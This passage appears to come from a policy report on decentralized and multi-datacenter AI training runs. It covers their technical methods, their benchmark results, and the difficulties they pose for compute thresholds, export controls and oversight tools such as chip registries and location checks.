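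The team used DiLoCo between servers, with 100 inner steps per round, which cuts traffic by a factor of 100. They also sent the outer gradients at 8 bits per number instead of 32, which cuts it by another factor of four. The total reduction is 400-fold, or 200-fold compared with ordinary training that already sends 16-bit gradients.

Each round of inner steps took 38 minutes. When all the servers were in the United States, synchronizing them typically took 103 seconds, so the GPUs were computing 96% of the time. With servers in Europe as well, synchronization took 382 seconds and the share of time spent computing fell to 86%. With Asia included, synchronization took 469 seconds and the share was 83%.

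These percentages somewhat overstate the run's efficiency because they leave out any additional computation that DiLoCo needs to reach the same quality. They also leave out the 30 to 60 minutes, every few days, when the other servers waited for a new one to copy the model. The system coped well with single departures, removing any server that sent no signal for six seconds. But when 4 of 12 servers disappeared at once, training became less stable and the team went back to a saved copy.

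INTELLECT-1's performance was unremarkable for its size. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, it scored 37.5%, slightly above the 35.1% of Meta's LLaMA-7B, a smaller model from 2023 that was also trained on 1 trillion tokens. LLaMA-13B, trained on the same number of tokens, scored 46.9%. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, INTELLECT-1 scored 72.3%, below both LLaMA models and several other 7-billion-parameter models. Epoch AI makes a more favorable comparison, placing it level with Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a much smaller model that used similar compute at about the same time. Neither comparison isolates the effect of DiLoCo, because the models also differ in their data and training recipes.

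### INTELLECT-2: scattered machines generate, one cluster learns

For its next model, Prime Intellect turned to reinforcement learning. Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-2*, started from QwQ-32B, an existing 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, and trained it further on mathematics and programming problems. Anyone could contribute a suitable machine. The process worked as follows:

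1. Relay servers sent the current model, a 62-gigabyte file, to the contributors' machines. This took 14 minutes on average.
2. Each machine generated answers to assigned problems and scored them. A correct answer earned 1 and a wrong one 0, with a penalty for missing a requested length.
3. The machine uploaded its answers, along with a compact fingerprint of the model's internal values, recorded every 32 tokens.
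4. Trusted validators checked a random sample of the uploads. If they rejected one, its contributor lost a deposit and had to leave the pool.
5. A central cluster collected 4,096 accepted answers, 16 for each of 256 problems. It updated the model to favor answers that scored better than others to the same problem, and then sent out the new version.

The fingerprints, part of a method called TOPLOC, stop contributors from saving money by running a smaller or altered model. A validator runs the finished answer through the correct model and compares the internal values with the fingerprint. Because the validator can process all the tokens at once, checking an answer is up to 100 times faster than generating it.

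A contributor could also try to cheat by having a small model write the answers and using the correct model only for the fingerprints. Validators could detect this because the correct model would give many of the tokens a very low probability. A fixed formula assigned problems to each machine so that contributors couldn't choose easy ones. Validators also rejected answers that ended at an implausible point, since contributors could save compute by cutting answers short.

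Reinforcement learning tolerates slow links because the contributors' machines only download the model and upload text, and never have to exchange gradients. A full batch would come to only about 160 megabytes of plain text even if every answer ran to 10,000 tokens. The download is large, but the machines can keep working with an older version of the model while the new one arrives. In the main run, sending out the model and collecting enough checked answers took about 43 minutes, while the central cluster needed 21 minutes per update, so the answers came from a model about two updates old. A correct answer from a slightly outdated model is still a useful example. In a test with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, Jaghouar and colleagues found that even a delay of four updates did no harm.

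This arrangement also leaves most of the computing to the contributors, who used about 4.5 times as much compute as the central cluster. This was partly because the team discarded every problem on which all 16 answers got the same score and generated more to replace them. But all the learning took place on one trusted cluster, so INTELLECT-2 is not evidence that strangers can jointly update a model of this size.

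The gains over QwQ-32B were small. The score on AIME 2024, a mathematics contest, rose from 76.6% to 78.8%, and the score on a programming benchmark rose from 66.1% to 67.8%. The AIME 2025 score was almost unchanged, going from 64.8% to 64.9%, and the score on a test of following instructions fell from 83.4% to 81.5%. The model also failed to learn to keep its reasoning to a requested length.

The AIME 2024 gain is probably too small to mean anything. The contest has 30 problems, so 2.2 percentage points is less than a single problem. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, tested nine smaller models repeatedly on mathematics benchmarks. On the smallest benchmarks, randomness in generating answers could alone shift a model's score by 5 to 15 points (one standard deviation). They also found that most attempts to improve one small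 reasoning model through further reinforcement learning produced no significant gain. Jaghouar and colleagues similarly explain their own result by noting that QwQ-32B had already had extensive reinforcement learning.

Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-3 used the same general approach on a larger scale, but Epoch AI notes that the company trained it in a centralized setting. *INTELLECT-3* (2025) reports that the model beat GLM-4.5 Air, which the Chinese developer Z.ai had made from the same base model, on every benchmark tested. That result supports asynchronous reinforcement learning, but it is not evidence for or against training over the internet.

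### Psyche and the Consilience run

Nous Research built its Psyche network for training with DeMo-style compressed updates. A program on the Solana blockchain, a public ledger maintained by many independent computers, coordinates the run by keeping the list of participants and starting each phase. A shared random number determines who trains on which text. Contributors send their updates directly to one another, so these large files don't pass through the blockchain. Randomly chosen "witnesses" confirm whose updates arrived.

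In 2025, Nous began using Psyche to train Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model, with only approved contributors. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) tested a version from the first run, trained on 1.2 trillion tokens, in *Covenant-72B*. It scored 24.2% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, and did worse than INTELLECT-1 on all seven of their benchmarks despite using almost five times the compute. They described the run as ongoing in March 2026, so the model may not have reached the final phase of training, which often raises scores.

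There is no sign that Nous has since finished Consilience. The company is also promoting an AI agent called Hermes, and Dina (2026) reported new funding for it in October in *Nous Research raises $90M to bring Hermes AI agent to businesses*.

### Covenant-72B: open participation at a larger scale

Covenant AI trained a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens and let anyone with suitable hardware take part. It used SparseLoCo, the sparse version of DiLoCo from *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025). After 30 inner steps, each peer divides its outer gradient into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sends only the 64 largest in each block. As in DeMo, each peer carries most of what it doesn't send over to the next round.

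Each transmitted number takes 2 bits for its value and 12 bits for its position in the block. A block therefore takes 64 × 14 = 896 bits, 146 times fewer than the 131,072 bits it would take at full 32-bit precision. Peers also communicate only once every 30 steps, so in total they send about 4,400 times less data than if they sent full gradients at every step.

Lidin and colleagues report that each round consisted of 20 minutes of computing and 70 seconds of communication, for a utilization of 94.5%. They give the peers' connection limits as 500 Mbps for downloads and 110 Mbps for uploads. These figures are hard to reconcile. Each compressed update is about 16 gigabits, and with 20 peers, each must download 19 of them, which would take about ten minutes at 500 Mbps. Downloading them in 70 seconds requires over 4 Gbps, which suggests that the stated limits were actually in megabytes per second.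 If so, the run needed connections far faster than most households have.

Most individuals also could not have supplied the hardware, since Covenant AI expected each peer to have at least eight NVIDIA B200 data center GPUs. At least 70 peers contributed over the run, with an average of 17 per round.

Covenant AI used a system called Gauntlet to deal with untrusted peers. A validator applies a peer's update to the model and measures whether the model gets better at predicting small samples of text, both from the text assigned to that peer and from other text. If the update helps more with the other text, the peer probably copied someone else's work or skipped its own, and it receives a negative score. The validator selects the best updates in each round, and the system scales down unusually large ones so that no single peer can dominate. Peers earn rewards through the Bittensor blockchain.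 The updates pass through storage run by one company, Cloudflare, so the network still relies on a central service.

TOPLOC can establish whether a contributor ran the right model, because validators can repeat the calculation with little compute. Gauntlet only estimates whether an update is useful, so it should catch lazy or clumsy cheating, but a peer could in principle submit an update that improves general performance while also teaching the model something harmful.

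Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, slightly more than the 65.6% of Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, a 2023 model trained on almost twice as many tokens. It did worse on HellaSwag, with 80.6% against 84.3%. The run showed that a group of independent contributors can produce a competent model of this size, which earlier runs had not shown. The comparison does not show that Covenant AI's method is as efficient as centralized training, because Covenant AI used newer data, including instruction examples in the final phase.

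Covenant-72B is the largest decentralized training run known to have finished as of late 2026. The compute figures in the table are estimates based on six operations per parameter per token.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Training FLOP | Who could join |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | approved contributors |
| Consilience, first run | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | approved contributors |
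| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | anyone with suitable hardware |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10²² | anyone with suitable hardware |

Pluralis-8B is more recent than Covenant-72B but used about an eighteenth of the compute. However, people could contribute to it with a single consumer GPU.

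## What training across many sites means for compute governance

Compute governance means overseeing AI development through the chips and data centers it needs. It has relied heavily on large training runs needing large buildings. Linked campuses and pooled machines both reduce that need. A company that links its campuses is still one company with large buildings, but a network of volunteers may have no owner or site.

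### Why governments watch compute

*Computing Power and the Governance of AI* (Heim, Anderljung and colleagues) gives four reasons why compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms. Training an advanced model takes thousands of specialized chips and a lot of electricity, so outsiders can detect it. Chips are physical objects, so a government can keep them from particular buyers. Officials can count chips and the operations those chips perform. Very few companies design or manufacture advanced chips, or make the equipment used to manufacture them.

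Detection is the only part of compute governance that depends heavily on large single sites. A scattered run differs mainly in lacking a conspicuous building that needs construction permits and enormous amounts of power. Controls on sales can still reach chips in a garage, because they come from the same few factories as chips on a large campus. Their operations also count the same toward a run's total, although the total is harder to add up when many owners each hold part of it.

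### What the legal thresholds cover

The European Union's AI Act sets its main compute threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, which gives the law as it stood in July 2026, a general-purpose model trained with more than that is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" and is therefore classified as posing systemic risk. Its provider must assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The provider must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed the threshold.

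The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP as a rough indicator that a model is general-purpose. Developers of general-purpose models have lighter duties, such as adopting a copyright policy and summarizing the training data. Open-source developers are exempt from some of these duties, but according to the Commission's *General FAQ*, they get no exemption if their model poses systemic risk. The Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2, 2026.

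California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Every developer above the threshold must publish a basic report on each new model it releases and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Only developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

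By the estimates in the previous section, Covenant-72B and the first Consilience run exceeded 10²³ FLOP, while INTELLECT-1 and Pluralis-8B did not. Covenant-72B would have needed 21 times as much compute to reach the EU's systemic-risk threshold and 208 times as much to reach California's.

Neither threshold depends on where the chips are. Under the Commission's guidelines, providers should count all compute that contributed to a model's capabilities, including the compute used to train any weights they merged or averaged. If eight DiLoCo workers each perform 2 × 10²⁴ operations, the total is 1.6 × 10²⁵, which exceeds the 10²⁵ threshold even though each worker performs only a fifth of that amount. The compute a model uses to generate text for its own training also counts, unless the developer makes the text public.

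An honest coordinator could easily estimate the total. The guidelines accept the formula used for the estimates above, which works however scattered the machines are, and allow an error of 30%. But the provider reports the figure, and officials may be unable to check it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed the rules in the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom and found that none had an independent technical means of checking such figures. A legal duty can therefore apply to a training run that no official would notice. California's legislature seems to have recognized this problem. From January 2027, a state agency must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, taking into account whether outsiders can verify who falls under them.

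### One owner with several sites

Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) argue in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that policymakers often confuse two developments that need different treatment. They use "distributed" for what this report calls multi-datacenter training, and expect it to reinforce the leading companies' dominance by easing their electricity constraints.

Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* (2025), drawing on the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, argues against alarm. Only about a dozen companies own data centers that could supply enough compute for a frontier model, even if they combine several sites, and those companies are easy to find. A government could track their chip purchases, and the fiber between sites requires construction work that is hard to hide.

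SemiAnalysis correctly forecast much of Microsoft's construction but could not establish what the company trained there. Outsiders can see a company's capacity much better than how the company uses it, so a regulator interested in particular runs needs the company's own records.

Transformer made an exception for reinforcement learning, which needs less communication and could therefore work with smaller sites and without new fiber. INTELLECT-2 showed that this is practical on a small scale. Using smaller sites would make it harder to track training through construction. But a frontier company would still need just as many chips, and its purchases would still show up in suppliers' accounts.

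### Many owners and perhaps no off switch

Decentralized training makes it harder to decide whom to regulate and how to stop a run. Kryś and colleagues point out that running a model at scale usually takes a data center, even when the developer has published the weights, and a government can order that data center to stop. In a fully peer-to-peer network, where the machines coordinate and check each other, there might be nobody to receive such an order.

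They also note that no training network had reached that point by mid-2025. Later runs did not either, because Pluralis and Covenant AI both kept some central services. When a group develops a model jointly, the Commission's guidelines usually treat the coordinator as the provider, but in some cases it may be the group itself. Under SB 53, a startup that organized a run above 10²⁶ operations would have to produce the basic report and the incident reports, but would need the risk framework only if its revenue passed $500 million.

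Open projects are also easy to notice because they have to advertise for contributors. A private arrangement among a few owners would be less visible. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, warns in general terms that distributed hardware can leave an enforcement gap, which regulations must be designed to close.

### How large decentralized runs could become

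All of this matters more if decentralized runs can produce models near the frontier. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest ones used about 1,000 times less compute than the largest frontier models. Their size had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while frontier training had recently grown 5-fold a year. If both rates continued, the gap would shrink by a factor of four each year:

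gap after t years = 1,000 × (5/20)ᵗ = 1,000 ÷ 4ᵗ

Since 4⁵ is 1,024, the gap would close in about five years. Epoch AI gives five and a half, perhaps because it used unrounded figures.

The trend does not seem to have held in 2026. Epoch AI placed the largest runs between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP, and Covenant-72B, at 4.8 × 10²³, is still within that range. Another 20-fold increase would have produced a run of about 10²⁵ by now. If frontier training grew 5-fold over the year, the gap is now roughly 5,000-fold. One slow year is weak evidence about a trend that rests on a handful of projects, but it is a reason not to treat the 2031 date as a forecast.

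Epoch AI doubted that the networks could gather enough machines, and compared them with two earlier projects. Folding@home, in which volunteers lent their computers for protein simulations, peaked at 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. Over 100 days that comes to about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, similar to the training compute of GPT-4 and others of its generation. Kryś and colleagues caution that protein simulation and AI training are very different, so the real figure might be lower. The Bitcoin network's equipment is worth about $30 billion, and the same money could build a gigawatt data center able to train a model with 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Bitcoin shows how much hardware people have bought when a decentralized network paid them to, but no training network yet offers comparable rewards.

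Epoch AI concludes that decentralized runs could grow by a factor of 50 to 5,000, and that the present growth rate could therefore last 3 to 6 years. That looks too long, because at the present rate of 20-fold a year, runs would grow by a factor of 50 in about 16 months and by a factor of 5,000 in under three years. An estimate of 3 to 6 years fits a rate of 4-fold a year, which is how fast the gap is closing.

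The limits also make the catch-up date less plausible. The largest frontier run in 2025 used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and 5-fold growth each year for five years would bring that to 1.6 × 10³⁰. To match that, a decentralized run would need about 500 times the compute that the Bitcoin comparison allows. Cheaper chips would raise that limit, but probably not 500-fold in five years. Frontier growth may also slow, in which case a decentralized run would need less compute to catch up.

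Fixed legal thresholds are much closer. At the old growth rate, a successor to Covenant-72B would pass the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP after about one year and California's threshold of 10²⁶ after less than two. A network the size of Folding@home could cross the first but not the second. By the time such a successor reaches 10²⁵ FLOP, that may be an ordinary amount of compute. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models were likely to exceed the EU threshold within months, and that the Commission had not committed to an update despite requests from experts and EU governments. The Commission can change the threshold, but the July text still had 10²⁵.

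### Do thresholds and export controls still work?

Dean Ball, a policy writer who now works at OpenAI, argued against compute thresholds in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* (2024). Compute keeps getting cheaper, so a fixed threshold gradually covers small companies as well. If legislators raise it, capable models fall below it, because developers also learn to get more from the same compute. Ball thought decentralized training would make thresholds even less effective, especially in rules that require cloud companies to identify customers who buy more than a certain amount of compute. Those rules work badly if each provider sees only part of a training run.

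He was not very worried about the leading companies, and he thought a frontier run on millions of personal devices unlikely. His argument is strong against checks on individual facilities but weaker against the EU and California thresholds, which apply to total training compute. Transformer proposed that cloud companies share information through a government program, since each may see only part of a run. The point about efficiency is harder to answer, and it would hold even if every run took place in one building. SB 53's revenue test protects startups from the heavier duties, but it also exempts a small developer with a dangerous model. The legislature acknowledged in the law's findings that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation.

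Distributed training weakens export controls less. Kryś and colleagues argue that the new methods change how developers can arrange their chips but don't reduce the number they need. If anything, developers need more, because DiLoCo loses efficiency with many workers. Large companies can also adopt any method that proves useful, so they should keep their lead. This argument is convincing for controls on the number and quality of chips, but it doesn't apply to proposals to limit the speed of connections between chips so that buyers can't combine them into large clusters. Ansari cites a warning that progress in distributed training makes the long-term value of such limits increasingly doubtful.

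### The case for decentralization

Some developers see weakening this form of oversight as a benefit. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) describes concentrated compute as a bottleneck that its training method "attacks", so that networks of smaller actors can train capable models. Kryś and colleagues take no side on whether decentralization is good overall, but they agree that cheap, collectively owned models could protect people and countries from depending on a few companies. Heim and colleagues, who favor compute governance, acknowledge that it can entrench powerful companies and authoritarian governments. How much power would spread depends on who can take part, and few individuals own the hardware that Covenant-72B required.

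The other claimed benefit is access to private data. People and companies hold conversations, vehicle records and video that they won't hand to an AI developer. They might let a model train on this data locally and share only the resulting updates, which would also keep the data inside national borders. The large open runs did not work this way. Covenant AI's check for cheating relied on validators having each contributor's text, so a network of strangers training on private data would need another defense against cheating.

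The position paper *Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* goes further and argues that decentralized training reduces the risk from frontier models, partly because it brings new governance structures. Contributors who object to a run can withdraw their machines, which gives them some collective control that a company's customers lack, but they lose that control once the finished weights are public. Kryś and colleagues suggest judging decentralized training by its marginal risk, meaning the harm that decentralized models add to what other models already make possible. If decentralized models stay well behind the frontier and defenses improve in the meantime, governments may not need to intervene.

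### What the proposed responses can and cannot see

Cloud companies already have much of the information a regulator would want. For billing and maintenance, they record which chips a customer uses, for how long, how the chips are connected and how much power they draw. Ansari reports that software can use such signals to recognize AI training with 95% accuracy, although nobody has tested it systematically against customers who try to mislead it. Customer checks also give providers a name and a stated purpose. Under one proposal, providers would add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning at set fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at code or data. None of this covers privately owned machines, and providers can't see a customer's accounts with other providers.

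A chip registry would cover privately owned hardware by giving every advanced chip an identity and recording its owners from the factory to disposal. Ansari considers this feasible in the near term, since fewer than two dozen plants made advanced chips in 2023. A registry would reveal a company with 100,000 chips at twenty sites as readily as one with a single campus. It would not show what the chips were used for, and it would start without records of chips already sold. That is a large gap, because the world already had computing power equal to 15.7 million H100s by late 2025. Household machines would probably remain outside the registry. Heim and colleagues recommend exempting small-scale computing to protect privacy, and registering gaming GPUs would be the kind of intrusion they want to avoid.

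Location checks could show whether a registered chip is where its owner claims. A server in a known place sends the chip a cryptographic challenge and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 2 milliseconds proves that the chip is less than 300 km away. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen servers would be enough and would cost under $1 million over several years. These checks would help to enforce export controls, but they wouldn't show whether a chip is taking part in a training run.

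Inspectors can check what records leave out by visiting a data center, counting the chips and comparing the count with the declared number. This requires no new technology, but visits take a lot of labor and give only occasional glimpses, and inspectors need an address. Needing an address is no obstacle to inspecting a dozen companies with large campuses, but it makes inspecting hundreds of homes unworkable. Monitoring electricity use also works better for large sites, and it cannot by itself distinguish AI training from other computing, such as climate simulation.

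Meters built into the chips would be the most direct way to count operations wherever they take place, but nobody has a working prototype. Ansari cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to 4 years, and that it would take another 4 years to get enough of the new chips into use. Meters therefore could not help much before the early 2030s.

Whistleblowers can report what a run is for and whether the declared figures are true, which counting chips can't reveal. SB 53 provides for confidential reports from employees, but *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) found that late amendments had narrowed who is protected. The protection matters because the law relies on companies to design their own safety practices and on government to verify what they disclose, as *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman et al., 2026) explains. New York and Illinois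 have adopted similar frameworks. Insiders are most useful when a company's staff know its plans. Someone who lends a GPU to an open network is not an employee, and may know little more about the run than its organizers have published.
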